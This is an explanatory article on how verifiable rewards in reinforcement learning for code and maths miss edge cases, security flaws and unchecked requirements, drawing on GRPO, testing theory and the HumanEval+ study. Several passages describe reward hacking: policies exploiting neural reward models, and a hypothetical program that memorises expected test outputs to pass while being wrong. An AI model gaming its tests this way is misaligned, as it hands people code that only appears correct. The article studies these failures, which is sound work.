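# Why test-based and rule-based rewards miss edge cases, security flaws and untested requirements

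## How does an automatic check become a reward?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer program scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code to see whether it works. This avoids the expense of human graders, but the reward reflects only what the program checks. A test suite runs code on a limited number of inputs and examines only the properties for which somebody wrote a test. Code can therefore earn full reward even if it crashes on an unusual input, has a security flaw, or lacks something the user wanted.

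A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For most of its training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make these probabilities fit a large body of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own outputs, and the training algorithm uses a score for each output to make high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, each complete output a rollout, and the score a reward. In older systems, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called the verifier.

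### One round of training

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe the process as a loop: collect outputs, compute rewards, update the policy. For a programming task, one round goes like this:

1. Developers supply a task, for example "write a function that takes a customer's name and returns the date of that customer's latest order", together with a set of tests. Each test pairs an input (a name in a trial database) with the expected output (a date).
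2. The policy writes several rollouts for the same task. They differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the policy's probabilities.
3. The verifier runs every rollout on the tests and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The training algorithm compares the rewards, then raises the probability of the rollouts that did better than the rest and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

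The loop then repeats with new tasks and a slightly different policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run, which trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded outputs. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on the final result and on whether the output followed a required format, not on the reasoning.

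### What can serve as a verifier

A test suite runs the policy's code and compares its output with the expected output. An answer-matching rule instead extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a stored one, which is why *DeepSeek-R1* required the model to put its mathematical answers in a marked box. This comparison takes care because one number can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for mathematical reasoning, avoided the problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. Rules can also check simple constraints on a reply, such as a length limit.

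Proof checkers and static analysers are another kind of verifier. They inspect a text without trying it on sample inputs. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. A static analyser searches source code for suspect patterns, such as a database command that includes raw user input. Neither covers everything a designer may want. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, points out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

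### Where the method came from

Unit tests served as a training signal before the term RLVR existed. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang et al., 2022) argued that imitation training wasted the information in the tests that accompany programming problems. It ran the programs the model generated and assigned −1.0 to code that did not compile, −0.6 to code that crashed, −0.3 to code that failed any test and +1.0 to code that passed them all. A program that failed one test out of twenty scored the same as one that failed all twenty.

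Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), a public recipe for training language models. They replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, drawn from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with constraints that a program could check. They left more complex verifiers to later work and pointed to earlier research on feedback from running code. Their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the same experiments, average scores across all their benchmarks tended to fall when they loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

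*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach popular a few months later. Its developers chose rules and tests over neural reward models for their reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large training runs, a failure known as reward hacking. For one code dataset, they gathered 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The official tests for these problems are not public, so the developers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated candidate tests. They threw out tests on which known-correct submissions gave the wrong output, then selected tests that exposed flaws in known-incorrect submissions. This fits the tests to mistakes that programmers had already made and submitted, so a policy that makes a new kind of mistake may still pass.

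A compiler accurately reports whether code compiles, so Srivastava and Aggarwal are right in a narrow sense when they write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". But designers usually want more than code that compiles or passes twenty tests. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pure reinforcement learning succeeds only with reliable reward signals. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, warned that current algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, although about 20% of the labels were wrong even in a carefully annotated collection of mathematical reasoning.

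### The intended reward and two kinds of error

Gupta and Joshi identify a verifier's mistakes by comparing the reward it returns with the reward the designer intends, which a perfect check would return. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects, as when a rule accepts only "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that fail. Test suites tend to produce false positives and answer-matching rules tend to produce false negatives, though Gupta and Joshi found exceptions to both.

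The designer chooses what the reward is intended to measure. A correct final number reached through faulty reasoning deserves its reward if the designer cares only about the number, but it is a false positive if the reasoning matters too. Likewise, a security hole makes a program wrong only if the designer meant "correct" to include "secure".

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 does not yet determine how strongly training should reinforce a rollout. On an easy task nearly every attempt passes, and one more pass carries little information. Shao and colleagues addressed this in *DeepSeekMath* with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades each rollout against the others for the same task. They used it with a learned reward model; *DeepSeek-R1* later combined it with tests and rules. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

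advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it as the square root of the average squared distance between each reward in the group and the mean. Some implementations divide the sum of squared distances by the group size minus one instead of the group size, which makes the advantages slightly smaller. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention and on the group size.

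Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also limits how much a single update can reinforce a rollout, and usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

The formula is simpler with pass/fail rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if a share p of the rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). Training therefore reinforces rare passes strongly. If only one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, whether it solved the task or passed the tests without solving it.

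### Eight rollouts

Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the order-lookup function from the example above. The table shows what happens under three different conditions.

| Condition | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: thin tests | 2 correct | 1 | +1 |
| | 2 wrong, but passing | 1 | +1 |
| | 4 wrong and failing | 0 | −1 |
| Case B: a stronger test | 2 correct | 1 | +1.73 |
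| | 2 wrong, now failing | 0 | −0.58 |
| | 4 wrong and failing | 0 | −0.58 |
| Case C: no security test | 4 working and secure | 1 | 0 |
| | 4 working but insecure | 1 | 0 |

In Case A, the trial database contains only customers who have ordered something. Two versions of the function are correct and pass. Two others also pass, although they would crash on a customer who has never placed an order. The remaining four return wrong dates and fail. Half the rewards are 1 and half are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing version gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failing version gets −1. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the crashing code as strongly as towards the correct code.

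For Case B, the developers add one test, for a customer without orders. Only the two correct versions still pass. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the correct versions each get (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58. Training now discourages the crashing versions, which it previously reinforced. It also reinforces the correct versions more strongly than before, because wrong versions no longer pass alongside them.

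In Case C, a better policy writes eight versions that all return the right result for every customer, with or without orders. Four of them, however, paste the customer's name straight into the database command, so anyone who enters a fragment of a command as a name could read or change other people's records. The other four prevent this by passing the name separately as data. The tests contain only ordinary names, so all eight versions earn a reward of 1. The mean is therefore 1, and the differences from it and the standard deviation are all 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the reward does not favour the secure versions. *DAPO* discards such groups because they contribute nothing to the update.

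These results do not depend on the details of GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, because it enlarges the advantages on questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. Some variants therefore omit the division. The advantages would then be +0.5 and −0.5 in Case A, +0.75 and −0.25 in Case B, and still 0 in Case C. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO, which compares the reward with a separate network's prediction instead of the group's mean. Under PPO too, a secure and an insecure program that pass the same tests get the same reward.

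Cases A and C show two different problems. In Case A, training makes the crashing code more common because the tests are thin. In Case C, all eight versions pass and security goes untested, so training leaves the policy's existing mixture of secure and insecure code on that task unchanged. An untested quality stays out of the update only when the whole group gets the same reward, so the line between the two problems is less firm than the table suggests. If four other rollouts had failed in Case C, the mean would have dropped below 1, and training would have reinforced the insecure versions along with the secure ones.

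### Three gaps

The order-lookup function can go wrong in three ways that its tests miss, and each needs a different remedy.

The customer without orders is an edge case, a valid but unusual input. The tests check the right property, whether the function returns the correct result, but none of them uses this customer. One more test of the same kind would cover the case.

Pasting the name into the database command creates a security vulnerability. The function gives the right result for every real customer, so adding more tests with ordinary names would not expose the vulnerability. Finding it requires a test with input an attacker might use, or a static analyser that recognises the pattern.

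An unchecked requirement is one that the specification or the user sets but no test or rule checks on any input. The shop might have asked that the function never copy customers' names into a log file. If the tests check only the returned date, a version that logs every name earns full reward. DeepSeek-AI ran into this problem when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a reward for accuracy and format alone. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language and accepted slightly worse performance so that people could follow the text.

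## Why does passing every test not show that a program is correct?

One extra test was enough to expose the order-lookup function's crash on a customer without orders, but with a new program, nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause trouble. A program is correct if, for every valid input, it returns an output that the specification allows. A test suite tries only a finite number of inputs, and each passed test confirms correctness only for the input it tried. A single failed test is enough to show that the program is incorrect, provided the test's expected output is right.

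In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated the problem with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know beforehand which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. He proposed reasoning about a program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

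The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that there are exceptions, because a tester can try every input if a function has a finite set of them. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take a little over an hour to test at a million tests per second. A function of two 32-bit integers would take about 585,000 years at the same speed. Lists and texts have no maximum length, so a tester can't try them all.

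### Rice's theorem

Analysing a program's code cannot always determine whether it is correct either. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no verifier can give the right verdict for every program and every specification. His theorem covers semantic properties, which depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

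The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program returns the square of its input. To find out whether a program A finishes on an input i, someone could write a new program that takes a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result and returns n × n. This new program computes squares if A finishes and never returns anything if A runs forever. Running the checker on it would therefore show whether A finishes, which contradicts Turing's result. The same construction works for other semantic properties.

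The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but people can still prove a particular program correct. They can also write programs in a restricted form, or add annotations, so that a machine can check the proof. A static analyser can err on one side, for example by flagging every program that might crash, along with some that never would. Møller and Schwartzbach explain in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate in some way like this.

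*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding models, cites Rice's theorem to support its view that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The citation is fair for a verifier that must handle arbitrary programs, but the theorem has little to do with the customer without orders. Ten tests miss faults because they cover only ten inputs, and would miss the same faults even if every property of programs were decidable.

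### How often random tests miss a fault

Simple probability shows how much a small suite is likely to miss. Suppose a program fails on a fraction f of inputs, and a tester picks inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so the probability that n tests all miss it is

(1 − f)^n

If a fault affects one input in a thousand (f = 0.001), the probability that ten tests all miss it is 0.999^10, or about 99%. With 1,000 tests the probability is still about 37%, even though that many tests hit the fault once on average. Reducing the probability to 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

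Suppose the program fails on exactly one 32-bit integer. Then f is 1/2^32, or about 0.00000000023, and even a million random tests have about a 99.98% chance of missing the fault. A 95% chance of finding it would take nearly 13 billion random tests. That is about three times as many as testing every integer once, because random draws repeat some integers.

The value of f depends on how the tester chooses inputs. If a generator picks list lengths evenly from 0 to 999, an empty list appears about once in a thousand tests. A tester who suspects that empty lists cause trouble will try one. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence, and traces the difference to the distribution of the test inputs. Testing with deliberately awkward inputs finds more faults per test, but the pass rate no longer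 estimates the program's reliability in ordinary use.

### What a run of passes establishes

The formula also works in reverse. If f were 3/n, the probability of passing n random tests in a row would be (1 − 3/n)^n, or roughly 5%. After n passes, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that f is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand passes put f below about 0.3%. Ten passes leave room for a program that fails on a quarter of all inputs. (The approximation is rough for so few tests; the exact bound is 26%.)

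Demonstrating high reliability through testing takes many runs. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, which compares runs of a program to draws from an urn, showing that the failure probability is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failure-free runs at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. Lowering that limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. These runs only put a bound on how often the program fails, and a program that fails very rarely can still be incorrect.

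The rule of three applies only to a program chosen before the tests are drawn and without regard to whether it would pass them. Training breaks this condition. If 1,000 different programs each fail on 30% of inputs, each has a 0.7^10, or 2.8%, chance of passing ten random tests, so about 28 will pass. Someone who kept only those 28 and applied the bound would wrongly conclude that each fails on at most 26% of inputs.

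Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection in every round, because each update favours the rollouts that passed. In the extreme case, a program could store the expected answers to all ten tests and return nonsense for everything else. It would pass every test even though f would be close to 1. More generally, the Qwen Team describe in *The Verification Horizon* how optimisation widens the gap between what a verifier measures and what people want. A fresh set of random tests, drawn after the program is final, would make the bound valid again, as long as nobody used the results to choose between programs.

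### Coverage and mutation testing

Testers who can read the program can also look for gaps in a suite by measuring its coverage. Statement coverage is the fraction of executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the fraction of branches they take, such as the two outcomes of an "if". Suppose a shop's program contains the line "if the customer is a member, take 10% off the price". One test with a member runs every statement, but full branch coverage also requires a test with a non-member.

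A stricter criterion requires testing every combination of the conditions within a decision, which means 2^n tests for a decision with n conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a closely related criterion for the most critical aircraft software.

Full coverage can still leave an obvious fault in place. This Python function computes an average:

```
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
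```

A function can compute the mean of a list in one statement, by dividing the sum by the length. A single test that checks that the mean of [2, 4] is 3 reaches 100% statement and branch coverage, because it runs that statement and the function has no branches. But the function crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. If the specification requires it to return 0 in that case, coverage can't reveal the fault, because it measures only the code that exists and the code to handle an empty list is missing.

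Mutation testing sets a harder standard. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different operator or a reversed condition. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the suite kills. Testers leave out equivalent mutants, which no test could kill because they behave exactly like the original. Finding them takes manual work, because whether two programs always behave alike is also undecidable.

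A tool might replace division with multiplication in the averaging function. The function would then return 12 for [2, 4] instead of 3, so the test would kill this mutant. Another mutant might use Python's whole-number division, which discards any fraction. It would still return 3 and survive, which suggests that the suite needs a test with a fractional answer. Adding [1, 2], whose mean is 1.5, would kill this mutant too. The improved suite would still not test an empty list.

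### Does coverage predict whether tests find faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested the link between coverage and effectiveness on five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random subsets of the tests each program's developers had written, 1,000 at each size. The sizes were 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests. They measured the coverage of each of the 31,000 subsets and the proportion of mutants it killed.

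Subsets with higher coverage killed far more mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For statement coverage, it was between 0.81 and 0.95 in all five programs. But larger subsets tend both to run more code and to kill more mutants, so the researchers next compared only subsets of equal size. The correlation fell every time, usually to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on subset size. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly better predictors than statement coverage. The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

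A weakness of their method was that, to avoid inspecting tens of thousands of mutants by hand, they assumed that any mutant the developers' complete suite failed to kill was equivalent to the original program. For Apache POI, this removed 35% of the mutants, some of which may have been faults that the developers never thought to test for.

Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reported a result that seemed to contradict this one in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, presented at the same conference. They argued that developers usually want to judge the suite they have and rarely compare many suites for one program. They therefore compared suites across many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants better than stricter kinds of coverage did. Adding the number of tests to their statistical model did not improve its predictions.

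Holmes and Gopinath later worked on the disagreement together. With Chen and other colleagues, they argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that holding the size of a suite fixed is misleading. Running more code usually takes more tests, so coverage and size rise together, and holding either one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. Suites may also grow because developers add tests to reach untested code. Developers don't set out to write a particular number of tests.

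Chen and colleagues then used 231 real faults from Java projects instead of mutants. For each fault, they built suites by picking tests at random and keeping only those that increased coverage, or only those that killed another mutant. Suites built either way detected more faults than random suites of the same size. Selecting tests by coverage worked at least as well as selecting them by mutants until the tests had covered everything they could. After that, only mutants could guide the selection, and the best results came from using coverage first and mutants afterwards.

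Inozemtseva and Holmes found that, in some programs, coverage is a poor way to rank finished test suites of equal size. Chen and colleagues studied a different question and found that coverage helps somebody choose the next test. Neither result means that full coverage shows a program is correct.

Coverage is an even weaker guide when the tests serve as a reward, because it is measured on one program. Developers can measure it on a reference solution, which they take to be correct, but every rollout is a different program and may contain branches that the reference solution lacks. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks under the original tests, but only 76.2% under a much larger set that they built. Its score rose to 86.0% when they kept only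 enough of the larger set to take the same branches, and to 82.9% when they kept only enough to kill the same mutants of the reference solutions. Each reduction therefore reversed more than half of the drop.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an expected output. Testers call the source of that output an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem. A person can work out the mean of [2, 4] but will not work out the answers for a thousand generated inputs. Developers therefore often run a reference solution and use its outputs as the expected ones, so any errors in those outputs end up in the tests.

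Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, which affected 11% of the tasks. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions checks whether a date is valid. For April, June, September and November, its author meant to reject any day below 1 or above 30. But the code leaves out a pair of brackets, and Python groups "and" before "or", so the program rejects days above 30 in every month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the mistake.

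Suppose a developer used this solution to generate tests for training. A correct rollout would accept 31 December and fail the test (a false negative), while a rollout with the same missing brackets would pass. Generating more tests from the same solution would not help, because the calculation with (1 − f)^n applies only if the tester recognises a wrong answer when it appears.

Liu and colleagues discovered the defects by writing their own solutions and comparing the outputs. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong, because two programmers can make the same mistake or misread a task in the same way. Sometimes a tester can check a general property instead of an exact answer. For example, a mean must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list, but a function that returns the median by mistake would also pass this check.

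Tests that people write can be wrong too. In training tasks built from changes to real software projects, the Qwen Team found tests whose expected output included a typo, so a rollout that spelled the word correctly would fail.

In other cases there is no agreed answer to record. Returning 0, raising an error and returning a special "no value" marker are all defensible ways to handle the mean of an empty list. If the specification allows only lists with at least one number, the one-line function above is correct, and a test with an empty list would be unfair. Liu and colleagues wrote down such conditions for 83 of the 164 tasks so that their generator would discard inputs with no defined answer. If the specification doesn't cover empty lists, whoever writes the expected output for that test decides what the program should do.

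## What did Liu and colleagues find when they added tests in 2023?

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark, to find out how much faulty code passes a small test suite. They applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks that each give the name and parameters of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6. The researchers tested programs from 26 language models on both versions, and almost every model scored lower on HumanEval+. About 14% of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite.

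Liu and colleagues used both sets of tests to evaluate models, not to train them. Their results show how often HumanEval's tests accept faulty programs, but not what a model learns when it is rewarded for passing such tests.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for test inputs. Each prompt contains the task's reference solution, a few of the existing inputs and an instruction, such as to cover corner cases. Three such prompts give about 30 inputs per task. ChatGPT can produce inputs that must meet a special condition, such as being a palindrome, which are hard to produce with traditional generators. But using ChatGPT to write hundreds of inputs for every task is too slow and expensive.

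A second stage, type-aware mutation, therefore makes many small variations on these inputs. (Mutation testing, described above, changes the program instead.) EvalPlus picks an input at random and alters it according to its data type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, and it removes, repeats or changes part of a text or an item in a list. EvalPlus adds valid new inputs to the pool and may alter them again later. For each task, the researchers aimed for 1,000 new inputs and allowed an hour.

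EvalPlus decides whether an input is valid by checking it against the conditions that Liu and colleagues wrote for 83 of the tasks. They call these conditions contracts. A contract might require a number to be greater than zero.

Finally, EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on every input and compares the outputs, which must match exactly apart from tiny differences between decimal numbers. Each test has a time limit of 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer, so a program that would return the right answer can still fail for being too slow.

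The original average of 9.6 tests makes HumanEval look slightly more thorough than it was. Four simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, had about 100 randomly generated tests each. Without those random tests, the average was 7.3, and at least one task had only a single test.

### A wrong program that passed the original tests

One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program equivalent to this one:

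```
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a) & set(b))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the function finds the common elements by turning both lists into sets. A Python set holds each element only once, in no guaranteed order. The second line sorts the result, as the task requires. The third line converts the sorted list back into a set, which can undo the sorting. This step was apparently meant to remove duplicates, but the first line had already removed them.

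The program passes the original tests because of how Python stores small sets. The standard version of Python normally puts each whole number in one of eight slots, chosen by its remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order. One original test uses the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. The common elements, 2 and 3, go into slots 2 and 3, so they come out sorted. Liu and colleagues show that the program fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The number 8 has remainder 0, so it comes out first and the program returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

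The list [6, 8, 1] is an ordinary input rather than an edge case, and many ordinary lists would have exposed the fault. The original tests missed it because there were only a few of them and their numbers happened to come out in the right order.

### How far the scores fell

Liu and colleagues report their results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs for a task passes all its tests. For the simplest version, greedy pass@1, the model writes one program per task and always chooses the most probable next token. For most models, the researchers also drew 200 random programs per task at each of four temperatures, settings that control how varied the output is. If c out of n programs pass, the estimate for that task is

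pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 10 of 200 programs pass, for example, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 41% and pass@100 is about 99.9%.

The table gives the greedy results for six of the models. Liu and colleagues report the pass rates, and the counts follow from them because each model wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks.

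| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Share of accepted programs that failed the larger suite | Share of faulty programs that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 (14%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 (13%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 (12%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 (6%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |
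| CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 of 85 (18%) | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| InCoder (6.7 billion parameters) | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 of 26 (23%) | 6 of 144 (4%) |

InCoder had the largest fall in greedy pass@1, at 23.1%. With random sampling, the largest falls that Liu and colleagues report are 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. These are all relative to the model's original score. GPT-4's score fell by 12.2 percentage points, which is 13.8% of 88.4. (The paper's text gives 13.1%, which does not match its own table.)

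The table's last column gives the false positive rate of the original tests, where a program counts as faulty if it fails the larger suite. The rate varies greatly between models. The original tests rejected 96% of InCoder's faulty programs but only about half of GPT-4's. A likely reason is that a weak model's programs often fail on almost any input, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes show up on fewer inputs. The counts are small, but they suggest that a false positive rate measured on one model may be far too low for a better one.

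Averaged over the models, the pass rate dropped on 156 of the 164 tasks. Liu and colleagues mention programs that mishandled combinations of conditions, and others that calculated Fibonacci-like sequences by a method too slow for the time limit. The 14% for GPT-4 may therefore include programs that were slow rather than wrong.

The larger suite also changed the ranking of the models. On HumanEval, WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied with ChatGPT, and Phind-CodeLlama had been slightly behind. On HumanEval+, both were ahead of ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that insufficient tests can lead to wrong rankings, but these examples are weak evidence for that. WizardCoder-CodeLlama led ChatGPT by two tasks. With random sampling, Phind-CodeLlama came first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder-CodeLlama third on both versions, for both pass@1 and pass@10.

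### Which of the extra tests mattered

Running more than 700 tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues looked for a smaller suite that would reject almost all the same programs. They set a requirement for the smaller suite, such as covering every branch of the reference solution that the full suite covered. An algorithm then repeatedly added the test that contributed most to the requirement until the suite met it.

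They tried three such targets, separately and together. Two were the branches taken and the mutants killed, the measures of test quality described above. The third was the set of wrong programs, written by other models, that the full suite rejected. For GPT-4, the results were:

| Tests | Average tests per task | GPT-4's pass rate | Faulty programs newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
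| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Chosen for killed mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Chosen for other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

Tests chosen only for branch coverage rejected 4 of the 20 faulty GPT-4 programs that the full suite rejected. Tests chosen because they had exposed other models' errors rejected 16. The comparison is not quite even, because the second method kept two or three more tests per task than the coverage method. The researchers left GPT-4's programs out when choosing the error-exposing tests, so its mistakes must have overlapped heavily with those of other models.

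This makes a collection of wrong programs useful to anyone writing tests. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 later used the same idea, selecting tests that exposed flaws in submissions known to be incorrect. However, the method first requires a large pool of candidate tests and a reliable way to recognise wrong programs. It can also miss new kinds of mistake. Three of GPT-4's faulty programs passed even the combined suite of 16 tests per task.

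### Corrections to the tests

EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from reference solutions, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all of HumanEval's solutions and found the 18 defective ones described above. These included the date checker. A generated input, 12-31-1999, revealed its missing brackets.

Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, criticise extended versions of HumanEval for taking expected outputs from the original, incorrect solutions. That criticism does not apply to HumanEval+, because Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions. They also note that one task description gives the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15, although it is 8. An older version of ChatGPT repeated the wrong answer, possibly because its training data included the benchmark. If so, adding tests would not make its score reliable.

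HumanEval+ also needed corrections. EvalPlus release notes list 19 tasks whose tests, descriptions, contracts or reference solutions the maintainers changed, though some of the changes were minor. For Task 32, which is to find a point where a polynomial equals zero, the maintainers first removed extreme inputs, then changed the contract, then corrected how the test judges an answer.

The same team extended MBPP, Google's collection of 974 short Python problems. MBPP's creators had checked 427 of the problems by hand. The EvalPlus team rechecked these, kept 399 and raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5, calling the result MBPP+. In April 2024 they removed another 21 problems, leaving 378, because EvalPlus had inherited wrong tests from MBPP. They also corrected some expected outputs and told users to expect scores about four percentage points higher on both the original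 and the extended tests. Some correct programs had therefore probably been counted as failures.

In June 2024, the maintainers made more corrections, improving the reference solutions for MBPP+ tasks 102, 459 and 559. In the EvalPlus change log, they credited Eval-Arena, which compares thousands of pairs of models on benchmarks to find suspicious tasks, including those on which better models tend to do worse.

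A corrected solution does not help if the task is unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, list twelve MBPP tasks that they consider ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, including tasks 102, 294 and 459. Task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests expect the largest whole number. The description supports either reading, so a program can follow it and still fail the tests.

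### Would newer models do better?

Programs that pass the original tests can still be wrong when newer models write them, even though Koohestani and colleagues note that recent models score close to 100% on HumanEval. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, made a similar comparison with a newer model than those in the 2023 study, while studying how well AI reviewers find faults in code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two programs for each of 540 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It had access to the public tests but not the larger, hidden suite. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the public tests, 110, or about 11%, failed the hidden ones.

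That is close to GPT-4's 14%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Dong's includes MBPP+ and the model could read the public tests. It is also unclear how many of the 110 programs were wrong. Two AI models judged that in 68 cases the task description did not determine the output the hidden test expected. Dong classified the failures only after seeing the results, one of the two judges was the AI agent that had run the study, and no human checked their verdicts. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat every failure on the larger suite as a fault the smaller one missed.

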